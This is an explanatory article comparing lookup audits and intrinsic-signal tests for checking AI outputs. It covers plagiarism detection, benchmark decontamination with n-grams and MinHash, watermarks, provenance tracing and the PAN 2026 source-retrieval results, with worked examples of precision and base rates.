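# Checking AI outputs against known sources, and where this fails when the outputs are new

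## Two ways to check what an AI system has produced

People who receive text, code or pictures from a generative AI system often need to know more than they can learn by examining the output alone. A software company may want to know whether generated code comes from someone else's project, and a teacher may want to know whether a chatbot wrote an essay. There are broadly two ways to check. A lookup audit compares the output with a stored collection of known items to find a match. A test for an intrinsic signal looks for a property of the output itself, such as a statistical pattern in its word choice. Researchers, companies and courts now use one or the other to look for leaked exam questions in a model's training data, find out what a model has memorized, argue about copyright, block harmful material and judge whether a result is new.

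The division is older than chatbots. The survey *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek et al., 2019) separates extrinsic detection, which compares a suspicious document with a collection of genuine ones, from intrinsic detection, which examines the document alone, usually for changes in writing style. Much of what plagiarism researchers learned about the two methods also applies to AI outputs.

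### The parts of a lookup audit

Every lookup audit needs a reference set, a measure of similarity and a threshold. The reference set is the stored collection that the audit searches. The measure scores how closely two items resemble each other, for instance by counting the consecutive words they share, and the threshold is the score required to report a match. The measure and the threshold together make up the match rule. Comparing an essay with every page on the web is infeasible, so large systems usually work in two stages, as Foltýnek et al. describe. A quick search picks out candidate sources, and a slower comparison then aligns their passages with the essay's. The slower comparison covers only these candidates, so it cannot recover a source that the quick search missed.

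Copilot, the coding assistant from the software-hosting company GitHub, has a built-in lookup audit. According to GitHub, it compares suggested code and the code around it (about 150 characters) with an index of all public repositories on the site. When 150 characters or more match, users who allow matching suggestions get a notice listing the repositories that contain the code and any licence the system found. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so the newest code may be missing. The check on suggestions in the editor also does not cover those a programmer has altered. GitHub says that typically under one percent of suggestions match, but this figure depends on the index and the match rule, and does not measure the share of Copilot's code that derives from public code.

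A test of intrinsic signals also uses a threshold, but it does not compare the output with a source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form for text. A detector D assigns a passage s a score D(s) and classifies it as machine-generated if D(s) ≥ δ, where δ is the threshold. The score may reflect a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the generator puts into its outputs for later detection, or habits of wording that the model has without anyone planting them.

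The difference matters most once a check has flagged something. A lookup match comes with the matching item, so a third person can compare the two and disagree with the result, but a signal score comes with nothing to compare. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated" for a student's essay, and points out that the number might be a probability, a rescaled model score, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-like.

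### Copied, machine-made, or bad

Three questions about an output are easy to confuse: whether it copies an existing work, whether a machine made it, and whether it is harmful (like a fraudulent message) or invalid (like an invented experimental result). Answering one doesn't answer the other two. For example, when a chatbot translates a published poem, the machine chooses every word, but the content belongs to someone else and the translation does no obvious harm.

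Lookup audits are well suited to detecting copying. *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents* (2019) reports that mature systems reliably find copied or moderately altered text, but only if the source is in the reference collection. A match proves that the wording is old, but doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong by reusing it. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, searched the training data of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, for text that the model had generated. One run of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred there some 45,000 times. It was the standard notice of the Apache software licence, which programmers are supposed to repeat. Intrinsic signals help only indirectly with detecting copying. A sudden change of style may mark a pasted passage, which then has to be checked by a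 reviewer or a lookup.

Matching a text against known sources does not show whether a machine wrote it. A chatbot can write an essay that matches nothing on record, and a student can copy an encyclopedia entry that people wrote decades ago. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism checks to universities, accordingly reports both a similarity score and an AI-writing percentage, which its *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* describes as independent of each other. Even a watermark, a signal planted in the text, supports only a narrow conclusion. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can show that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, confirm that a person wrote an unmarked text, or detect the work of another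 company's model. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, so the content of a marked text may be entirely borrowed.

A lookup can establish that a model wrote a text in one special case, where the company that runs the model keeps a copy of everything the model produces. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes such a system. The provider stores each output, lets outsiders submit a text, and searches the store for an output with approximately the same content. In a test on 15 million stored outputs, this method detected paraphrased text better than the other detectors compared. But the store covers only one provider, and it raises problems of privacy and cost. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) favors signals over lookup. Companies that sign it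 must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, while logging outputs for later lookup is optional and is not enough on its own.

Schnell would divide the question of origin further. Calling a text machine-like describes its statistics, while saying that a machine produced it is a claim about its history. Certifying that a particular student wrote it under particular conditions takes a third kind of evidence. An accusation of cheating requires that third kind, but a detector can show at most that the text is machine-like.

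Both approaches can show only indirectly whether an output is harmful or invalid. If the reference set is a list of known harmful items, a match is good evidence of harm, but only because somebody has already judged the item on the list. A lookup can also test whether an output is true, and then a match counts in its favour. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes checking machine-written autobiographical entries, scene by scene, against the documented record of the person's life. The models that wrote the entries had worked from a template, two sample days and a daily quotation, without access to that record. The audit excluded the saved chatbot conversations from its reference set, since material that had produced the entries could not corroborate them. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) uses the signal approach to look for fabricated results tables in scientific papers, by having a language model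 score how likely the tables' contents are. Because a false accusation could seriously harm a human author, the study evaluates the method only as a screening tool. That limit seems right, since a genuine experiment may produce an odd-looking table and a fabricated table may look ordinary.

### From verbatim copies to new work

AI outputs range from verbatim copies to work with no particular source. Near-verbatim text differs from its source only by small changes in wording, spelling or punctuation. A paraphrase keeps the content but replaces the words and often the sentence structure, and a translation replaces both completely. Further along the range is work that borrows only an idea or a plan. Foltýnek et al. order the forms of plagiarism in much the same way, by whether the copy preserves characters, syntax, meaning or only ideas. At the far end they put ghostwriting, where a third party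 writes an original text for someone else to submit. It is the only form that comparison with a source cannot expose, because it has no source, and the same is true of a new essay written by a chatbot.

A rule that matches text by shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, can fail after a very small change in wording. The sentence "A train leaves the station at noon travelling sixty miles an hour" has twelve words, so it contains ten 3-grams ("A train leaves", "train leaves the" and so on) and five 8-grams. If "noon" is changed to "midday", seven of the 3-grams survive, but none of the 8-grams do, because "noon" is the seventh word and every run of eight words includes it. A rule that requires one shared 8-gram would therefore find no match between the two sentences, although they differ by only one synonym. If the last word, "hour", had been changed instead, four of the five 8-grams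 would have remained.

The paraphrase "Departing at twelve, a train moves at 60 mph" describes the same journey as the original but shares no 3-gram with it. Their longest common run of words is "a train". A sentence from a different problem, "A cyclist sets out at nine and rides at twelve miles an hour", does share a 3-gram with the original, "miles an hour". The 3-gram count therefore rates the unrelated sentence as closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase. Lowering the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also catch the cyclist sentence. A rule meant to catch paraphrases has to compare meaning in some way.

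Searching for short n-grams can find copied text despite small edits, but it also produces accidental matches. Merrill and colleagues measured how often this happens by searching the Pile, a large training corpus, for n-grams from Reddit posts and scientific papers that appeared after it was collected. Only 5% of the 2-grams in this later human writing were new, compared with 98% of the 10-grams and practically all of the 100-grams. If any shared pair of words counted as a match, nearly everyone's writing would therefore be flagged as copied. Requiring ten words in a row is much safer, though about one in fifty 10-grams in new human writing still appears in the older corpus.

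### Counting the mistakes

Any choice of threshold trades one kind of mistake for another, and three rates describe the result. Recall is the share of the items sought that a check finds. The false positive rate is the share of all other items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Precision is the rate that matters to someone who has just received a flag, but it also depends the most on circumstances outside the check.

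In this example, an auditor runs two checks on one million outputs, 1,000 of which are bad by the auditor's definition. The rates in the first two rows below are invented for illustration.

| | Signal test | Lookup audit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Bad outputs flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Innocent outputs flagged | 9,990 of 999,000 | about 10 of 999,000 |
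| Precision | about 8% | about 91% |

The signal test finds nine times as many bad outputs as the lookup, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong because its one-percent error rate applies to 999,000 good items. Which check is better depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the output to a human reviewer, 10,890 reviews to find 900 bad items may be worthwhile. If it deletes the output or starts a disciplinary case, 9,990 false flags are probably far too many. Combining the checks does not remove this trade-off. An auditor who acts only when both checks flag an output will find at most the lookup's 100 bad items, and one who acts when either does will get at least 9,990 false alarms.

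Precision also depends on the base rate, the proportion of bad items in the population. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of all essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of the essays the same detector flags are AI-written.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text it is used on and the threshold chosen, so a quoted rate is informative only when both are given. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on benchmark human text, and measured higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates were causing them. Language can make a much larger difference. In *Unchecked or Falsely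 Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, one public detector flagged 81.4% of the passages that people had written, and on the whole gave human text higher machine scores than machine text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for two commercial products on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. But for one of them, GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Turnitin withholds AI-writing scores between 1% and 19% because it found more false positives in that range.

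The table's recall figures don't show which kinds of bad output each check misses. The 100 that the signal test misses may be of many kinds, but the 900 that the lookup misses are likely to have something in common. If 100 of the bad outputs are copies of items in the reference set and the other 900 are not, the lookup finds every copy and none of the others, so its 10% recall is an average of 100% on copies and 0% on the rest. If the people or models producing bad outputs switched from copying to composing, recall would fall towards zero. Precision among the few remaining flags could stay high, so an auditor who watched only the flags might not notice the problem.

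## The case for matching outputs against known sources

Supporters of lookup audits value them because anyone can inspect a match. *MiST* (2026), a report on training language models for cybersecurity, describes a check of the training data that saves flagged examples with the matching n-grams so that a person can review them by hand.

A lookup also works without the model because it compares texts with other texts. A developer can run it before training begins, and an outsider can check an output without the developer's help. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched training data directly after noting that methods that don't examine it had failed to detect contamination accurately.

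Supporters also say that false alarms are rare and that a search can cover a web-sized corpus, but whether either is true depends on how the search works.

### Screening a training corpus

Much of the published detail comes from decontamination, where developers remove test items from training data before a model learns from them. The test items are the reference set, and developers search the training documents for pieces of them. The Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models with their training data, has a tool for this called decon. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of language models, explains how the tool works.

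decon first splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read. It cuts the text into overlapping n-grams and turns each into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same words. The numbers go into an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, this lists the places where each entry occurs, here the test items that contain each n-gram. The tool then samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up. Nearly all lookups find nothing, which keeps the search fast. After a hit, the tool moves outward in both directions and records which test items continue to match. An item drops out only after 11 misses, so a few inserted or altered words do not end the comparison.

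The score for a question is the weighted share of its n-grams that the tool found:

O = (total weight of the shared n-grams) / (total weight of all n-grams in the question)

The weight, called inverse document frequency, is high for n-grams that occur in few documents. Suppose a question has six stock n-grams with weight 1 and four distinctive ones with weight 4, for a total of 22. A document that shares only the stock phrases scores 6/22, or 27%, and one that shares only the distinctive phrases scores 16/22, or 73%. A plain count would reverse the ranking, with scores of 60% and 40%. decon then combines the scores for each item's parts. For an item with an answer but no passage, the question normally counts for 0.75 and the answer for 0.25. Short items must match more closely than long ones.

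*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows decon in use on a very large corpus. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the report in November 2026 with six language models, most of their training data and the code. The team scanned every data source against 208 benchmarks, searching for questions with 8-token n-grams instead of the default of 5 to require a longer overlap. It then deleted the whole of any document that scored 0.85 or higher against one of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, and logged every removed line. Items from the other benchmarks may remain, which matters to anyone who later tests the models on them.

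The main count covers 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro account for 85% of the matches. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated. However, the threshold probably left some copies in place. If the team kept decon's normal weights, a document that reproduced a question exactly but omitted the answer would score about 0.75, too low to be removed.

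The K2 Team says the search will not find benchmark items that have been paraphrased or translated. This is a serious gap because the project produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text, and the team names synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way test items can enter the corpus. About 172,000 of the removed matches scored 0.95 or higher, which means they were nearly exact copies. These counts don't show whether reworded copies are rare in the corpus or just undetected.

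### How long a match should be

Choosing n means balancing missed copies against accidental matches. Long n-grams miss copies because one changed word can break every match, as the sentence about the train showed. They are also useless for short items. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that an 8-gram rule is impractical for test sentences with fewer than eight words. Short n-grams match phrases by accident. Singh and colleagues give the example of "a mosaic with chips of", a fragment from a mathematics word problem.

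Many developers follow OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) in using 13-grams, but even these produce accidental matches. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists some that occur all over the web, such as the answer options "a true true b false false c true false d false true". Phi-4's developers keep a list of common 13-grams that they do not count as evidence, and they use 7-grams to measure how much of a test item a document shares. For the open training corpus presented in *MixtureVitae* (2025), the developers instead delete exam instructions and very common words before making the n-grams. They then discard every n-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's practice questions, since such a phrase cannot identify a test question.

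To find the best rule, Singh and colleagues tested how well each one flagged the items on which a model has an unfair advantage. They compared a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items that the rule left unflagged, using 13 benchmarks, seven models, and n set to 8, 10, 13 or 20 tokens. For almost every benchmark 8 worked best, and larger values missed contamination that had raised scores. Counting only the longest matching passage also worked better than adding up scattered fragments. This rule detected a significant advantage in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, while the three alternatives each detected one in 33 to 37.

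Singh and colleagues' result supports the K2 Team's use of 8-grams over the traditional 13-grams. It does not show that 8 is better than decon's default of 5, because 8 was the shortest length tested.

Contamination rates from different projects are hard to compare. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every row of a web corpus that shared at least one 13-gram with a benchmark, which came to 0.13% of the rows. *FLUX* (2026) ran the decontamination tool decon on about 62 million documents and flagged 243, or roughly 0.0004%. The two projects used different corpora, benchmarks and match rules, so the difference between these rates does not show that one corpus is cleaner.

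### Searching text by the terabyte

An inverted index of test items is small because benchmarks are small. Searching for arbitrary text requires an index of the whole corpus, and that index can be much larger than the corpus. Merrill and colleagues studied n-gram novelty with an index 29 times the size of the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 0.44 times in *INFINI-GRAM MINI* by using the FM-index, a compressed index that biologists use to search genomes.

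The FM-index is based on a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The FM-index stores the letter that comes just before each ending, and searches for a phrase from its last letter to its first. To count "ana", it starts with the three endings that begin with "a". The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. The endings that begin with "na" are "na" and "nana", and both come after an "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not on the size of the text. The stored letters compress well because equal letters tend to fall next to each other. The index can also reconstruct the text from them, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the text or the full suffix array.

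Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine, and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second, but a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

To measure contamination, they cut each test item into overlapping 50-character substrings, one starting at each word, and calculated the share that appears in the corpus:

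η = (number of substrings found at least once) / (number of substrings)

An item is clean if η, the share of its substrings that match, is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. Capitalization and punctuation must match exactly. A 50-character substring spans about nine English words, so changing one word in the middle of a copied question stops about nine substrings from matching. In a question with 30 substrings, η would fall from 100% to about 70%, and the item would no longer count as dirty.

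They checked 24 benchmarks this way and found notable contamination in 12. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for six of these benchmarks in four corpora: the Pile, which ends in 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that ends in 2022; and two crawls from early 2025 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
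|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The AIME-2024 problems did not exist when the two older corpora ended, and 10% of that benchmark is only three problems. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the crawl included the article.

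These data are also the best evidence that false alarms are rare. A language model sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. Depending on the corpus, 58% to 83% of the items had both the question and its answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 11% to 30% had the question without an answer. Only 1% to 3% were false alarms, most of them very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" turned up in a jumble of unrelated sentences. These figures cover only items above the strict 80% cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is presumably higher among those that are merely suspicious.

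### Near-duplicates and images

Exact search is a poor way to find near-identical documents, such as two versions of a news story. Developers usually compare these by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams two documents share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined. Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns a number to every n-gram in a document, and the computer keeps only the smallest. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short fingerprint. For each function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the fraction of numbers that match between two fingerprints estimates that similarity.

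For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute gave each document a fingerprint of 286 numbers, computed from its 5-grams and split into 26 bands of 11. Two documents became candidates if all 11 numbers agreed in at least one band. For documents with similarity J, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^11)^26, which is about 90% at a similarity of 0.8, 9% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.5. The developers then calculated the similarity of each candidate pair to remove false matches. This step cut the web corpus from 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion.

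MinHash works better on documents than on sentences. Changing one word in a 1,000-word article leaves its 5-gram similarity to the original at about 0.99. Replacing "noon" with "midday" in the sentence about the train lowers its 3-gram similarity to 0.54, because the two versions share only seven of their thirteen distinct 3-grams.

Images need another kind of fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can only find identical files. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and online platforms use it, for example, to recognise known abuse images. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains a simple version. The computer converts the picture to grey, divides it into a 5-by-5 grid, and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average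 and 0 for the others, which gives a string of 25 digits. Two pictures match if their strings differ in no more than a set number of places. Real systems use more digits and different features. Meta's PDQ, for example, represents the picture as a sum of waves.

Perceptual hashing compares how whole pictures look, not the objects in them. Ofcom points out that similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. These matches can also be harder to inspect than text matches. Many databases hold only the hashes, sometimes because possessing the original images would be illegal, so an outsider may be unable to confirm that an entry belongs there.

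### Missing sources and undisclosed training data

A search finds only what is in the reference set, as critics point out. This matters less for decontamination, where the developer holds both the benchmark and the training data and so can search every relevant source. For checking outputs, developers can expand the reference set. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,500 machines 19 hours. That index would still leave out private documents and anything that is not on the web.

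Even a complete reference set does not let an n-gram search reliably find reworded text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* asserts that a model whose training pool has no benchmark overlap cannot have memorized the test items, but this is true only of copies that a 13-gram search can find. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) also flags any document with a shared 13-gram, but acknowledges that this check does not rule out paraphrased leakage. Some projects now go beyond n-grams. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a language model to judge candidates selected by two similarity measures, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses embeddings to look for semantic duplicates.

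The other objection is that outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data because the developer keeps it secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

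European law has so far changed this only a little. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what to include. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports that its researchers found 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and thought that 20 more models should have had one. Nobody could build a reference set from these summaries, because most providers said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl without saying which version, and none named the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them.

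Supporters of matching can rightly reply that some checks don't require the training data. Whether an output copies a published work depends only on the output and the work. Checking whether a model trained on a particular test does require the training data, and a public crawl is only a partial substitute. A match in Common Crawl shows that the test was available to any developer who used that crawl, but not that a given model learned from it. Developers can search their own data and publish the result, but readers then have to trust the company because they can't inspect the evidence themselves.

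### Tracing outputs to open training data

When training data is open, outsiders can search it for matches themselves. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a response that appear word for word in the training data of the Allen Institute's models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

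For each position in the response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. To do this, it looks up where the rest of the response would fall in a suffix array, which is an alphabetical index of the data. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries. The tool drops runs that lie inside longer ones or continue past the end of a sentence. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average in the speed test, it keeps 23 runs. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping runs, and ranks the documents by how many of their important words also appear in the prompt and the response.

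Liu and colleagues suggest several uses for the tool. A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open web pages that contain the same words and judge how reliable those pages are. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When a model solved a math competition problem, the tool found one line of the model's calculation in the post-training data.

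None of these matches proves that the model took the words from the document shown. The phrase may have appeared on many other pages in the training data, or the model may have put it together from common parts. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes or as supporting evidence. Even the top-ranked documents are often only loosely related to the response. When a language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

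Exact matching also makes the tool sensitive to small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on lightly edited code. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source first. Each edit interrupts the exact match, and the remaining short pieces occur in so many files that the true source no longer ranks first.

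## The case for matching meaning instead of words

Searches for exact runs of words miss paraphrases, translations and even lightly edited code. Many researchers blame the rule for what counts as a match, not the lookup itself, and expect a rule that compares meaning to find the source. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that plagiarism detection has to move from comparing words to comparing meaning. They add that detecting AI-generated text would be no substitute, because researchers now legitimately use AI to polish and expand their papers.

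### How a search by meaning works

A neural network can turn a passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its training gives passages with similar content similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A good embedding model should give a high score to "Departing at twelve, a train moves at 60 mph" and the original sentence about the train, even though they share no 3-gram.

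Most systems combine embeddings with BM25, a method search engines have used for decades. BM25 scores a document by adding up the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, repetitions of a word add less and less, and a correction keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they are long. Because BM25 ignores word order, changing one word removes only that word's match, whereas in an n-gram search it removes every matching sequence that included the word.

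A typical system first splits the suspicious text into sentences or paragraphs and runs both searches for each piece. It then has to merge two lists whose scores are on different scales. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the positions in the lists:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

A document that comes first in one list and 40th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. A document that comes fifth in both scores 2/65, or about 0.031, so it ranks higher. Finally, a slower model evaluates each of the best candidates together with the query. An embedding model processes each text separately, so it can miss a detail that a direct comparison would catch. Developers use much the same method to look for reworded test questions in training data.

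### Finding the sources of machine-written papers

PAN, a yearly series of text analysis competitions, tested such systems in 2026 on papers that language models had assembled from existing articles. In 2025, entrants had received each plagiarized document with its source and only had to match up the paragraphs. The 2026 competition, as planned in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), brought back the task of finding the source. Entrants had to search 100,000 scientific articles for the ones used to assemble a suspicious paper.

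Greiner-Petter and colleagues began with 1,000 groups of related articles, chosen so that none were near-duplicates. Four language models merged two, three or four articles from each group into a new paper. The models added the articles one after another, so the new paper usually kept the most material from the last one. The main test used 200 of the 898 usable papers as queries: 32 with two sources, 122 with three and 46 with four.

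The organisers used several measures. Recall@100 is the share of a paper's true sources that appear among the first 100 results. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first true source. The main measure, nDCG@10, covers the first ten results and gives more credit to sources that rank high or contributed a lot. Each source has a grade, rel. In a three-source paper the last article added has grade 2 and the others have grade 1. (The grades are 3, 2, 1 and 1 for four sources, and 1 and 1 for two.) A source at position i earns

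(2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. For a three-source paper that maximum is 3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13. A system that puts the main source first and misses the other two therefore scores 3/4.13, or 0.73. One that puts the two lesser sources on top and misses the main one scores only 0.39.

The table gives the best run of each of the six teams, along with three simple baselines. A dash marks systems that returned only ten results.

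| System | nDCG@10 | Recall@100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLP (BM25 and embeddings, by sentence) | 0.799 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| Fsu-AIGC-Detector (method unpublished) | 0.643 | – | 0.892 |
| ENGsTF (BM25, embeddings and a judging model) | 0.642 | 0.840 | 0.908 |
| FosuAI (BM25, by paragraph) | 0.626 | – | 0.935 |
| Baseline: BM25 | 0.553 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Baseline: embeddings | 0.391 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
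| Bedratiuk-Lab (embeddings and reranking) | 0.385 | – | 0.619 |
| Baseline: matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.220 | 0.321 |
| NLP-DE (method unpublished) | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.137 |

The winning team, JLP, found 96% of the sources within its first 100 results. This is strong evidence that a lookup can find the sources of thoroughly rewritten text if they are in the reference set. Most of the other teams often found one source and missed the rest. By the formula above, a system that always ranked one top-graded source first and found nothing else would average about 0.70, which is higher than the score of every team except JLP.

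However, the organisers had selected the 200 papers partly because they were traceable. Two language models scored each candidate on qualities such as how many searchable clues it contained and whether more than one source was visible, and a third model made the final choice. The scoring also penalised papers that were too easy to trace. One untraceable paper still got through, and every system scored zero on it. It discussed digital health tools and mental well-being, while its supposed sources were about turning stories into videos and about computer vision.

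The organisers also tried a less controlled set of 543 papers. For these, one model received three articles at once, and nobody filtered the results for traces of the sources. BM25's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.832 to 0.570, so a true source came near the top less often. The winning team, JLP, had not submitted its code, so its system has no score on this set. Greiner-Petter and colleagues doubted whether some of these papers kept enough source material to count as plagiarism, so they left the set out of the main ranking. When a search finds no source for such a paper, the score is the same whether the search failed or there was nothing left to find. These two cases are even harder to tell apart when an AI-written paper has borrowed only an idea.

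### Why word matching did better than expected

The embedding baseline did much worse than BM25, scoring 0.391 against 0.553, which suggests that comparing words isn't the whole problem. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think the main reason is that technical terms survive rewriting. A language model can reorder a sentence and replace its verbs, but the name of a particle or an algorithm usually has no synonym. Physics and computer science, where such names are common, supplied most of the sources. BM25 gives these rare words the most weight, even if everything around them has changed. Numbers survive too, because models tend to treat them as facts and leave them unchanged. The baseline that compared only numbers found 22% of the sources.

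Part of the success at PAN therefore came from matching vocabulary, and it may not carry over to student essays or fiction, which contain fewer technical terms.

The embedding baseline was also handicapped by representing each suspicious paper with a single embedding, which had to stand for up to four sources. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, applied the same embedding model to the same 200 papers, but compared single sentences with short chunks of the sources. The score rose to 0.743, while BM25 reached only about 0.50 in their tests. They searched 86,822 articles, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the official ones, but the gap is too large to dismiss. JLP likewise found that single sentences made better queries than passages of up to ten sentences or the full paper. Comparing meaning seems to help, as long as each piece of text is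 small enough to come from one source.

### Judging the best candidates

The last stage of the pipeline can worsen the results of the earlier ones. Team ENGsTF scored 0.613 with BM25 and embeddings, but the score fell to 0.491 when a judging model reordered the best candidates. Blending the model's scores with the earlier ones, instead of replacing them, raised the score to 0.642.

A chatbot can also be a poor judge. Guo and colleagues prompted a small model, Llama 3 8B, to look for plagiarism in pairs of documents based on the 2025 competition, and it flagged more than 99% of the pairs that contained no plagiarism. Stronger models may do much better. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo did well.

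Their own method does not ask for a verdict. It measures how much better a language model predicts the suspicious text P when the possible source S is in front of it:

D = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

A large positive D means the source made the text much easier to predict. To check that the gain came from reused content, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the true sources with unrelated news text. The gain on plagiarized passages grew as they kept more of the source, while the gain on newly written passages stayed near zero. Reordering the top 1,000 candidates for each PAN 2026 paper by a blend of D and the earlier ranking raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832.

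The method was less reliable at deciding whether a given pair was plagiarized. On the 2025 pairs, it caught 97% of the plagiarized ones but also flagged 20% of the rest. Simple embedding similarity flagged 66% of the non-plagiarized pairs, and n-gram overlap flagged 39%. The new method's precision was 92%, but only because about 70% of the pairs were plagiarized. If 1% of pairs were plagiarized, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%, which is far too low for automatic accusations.

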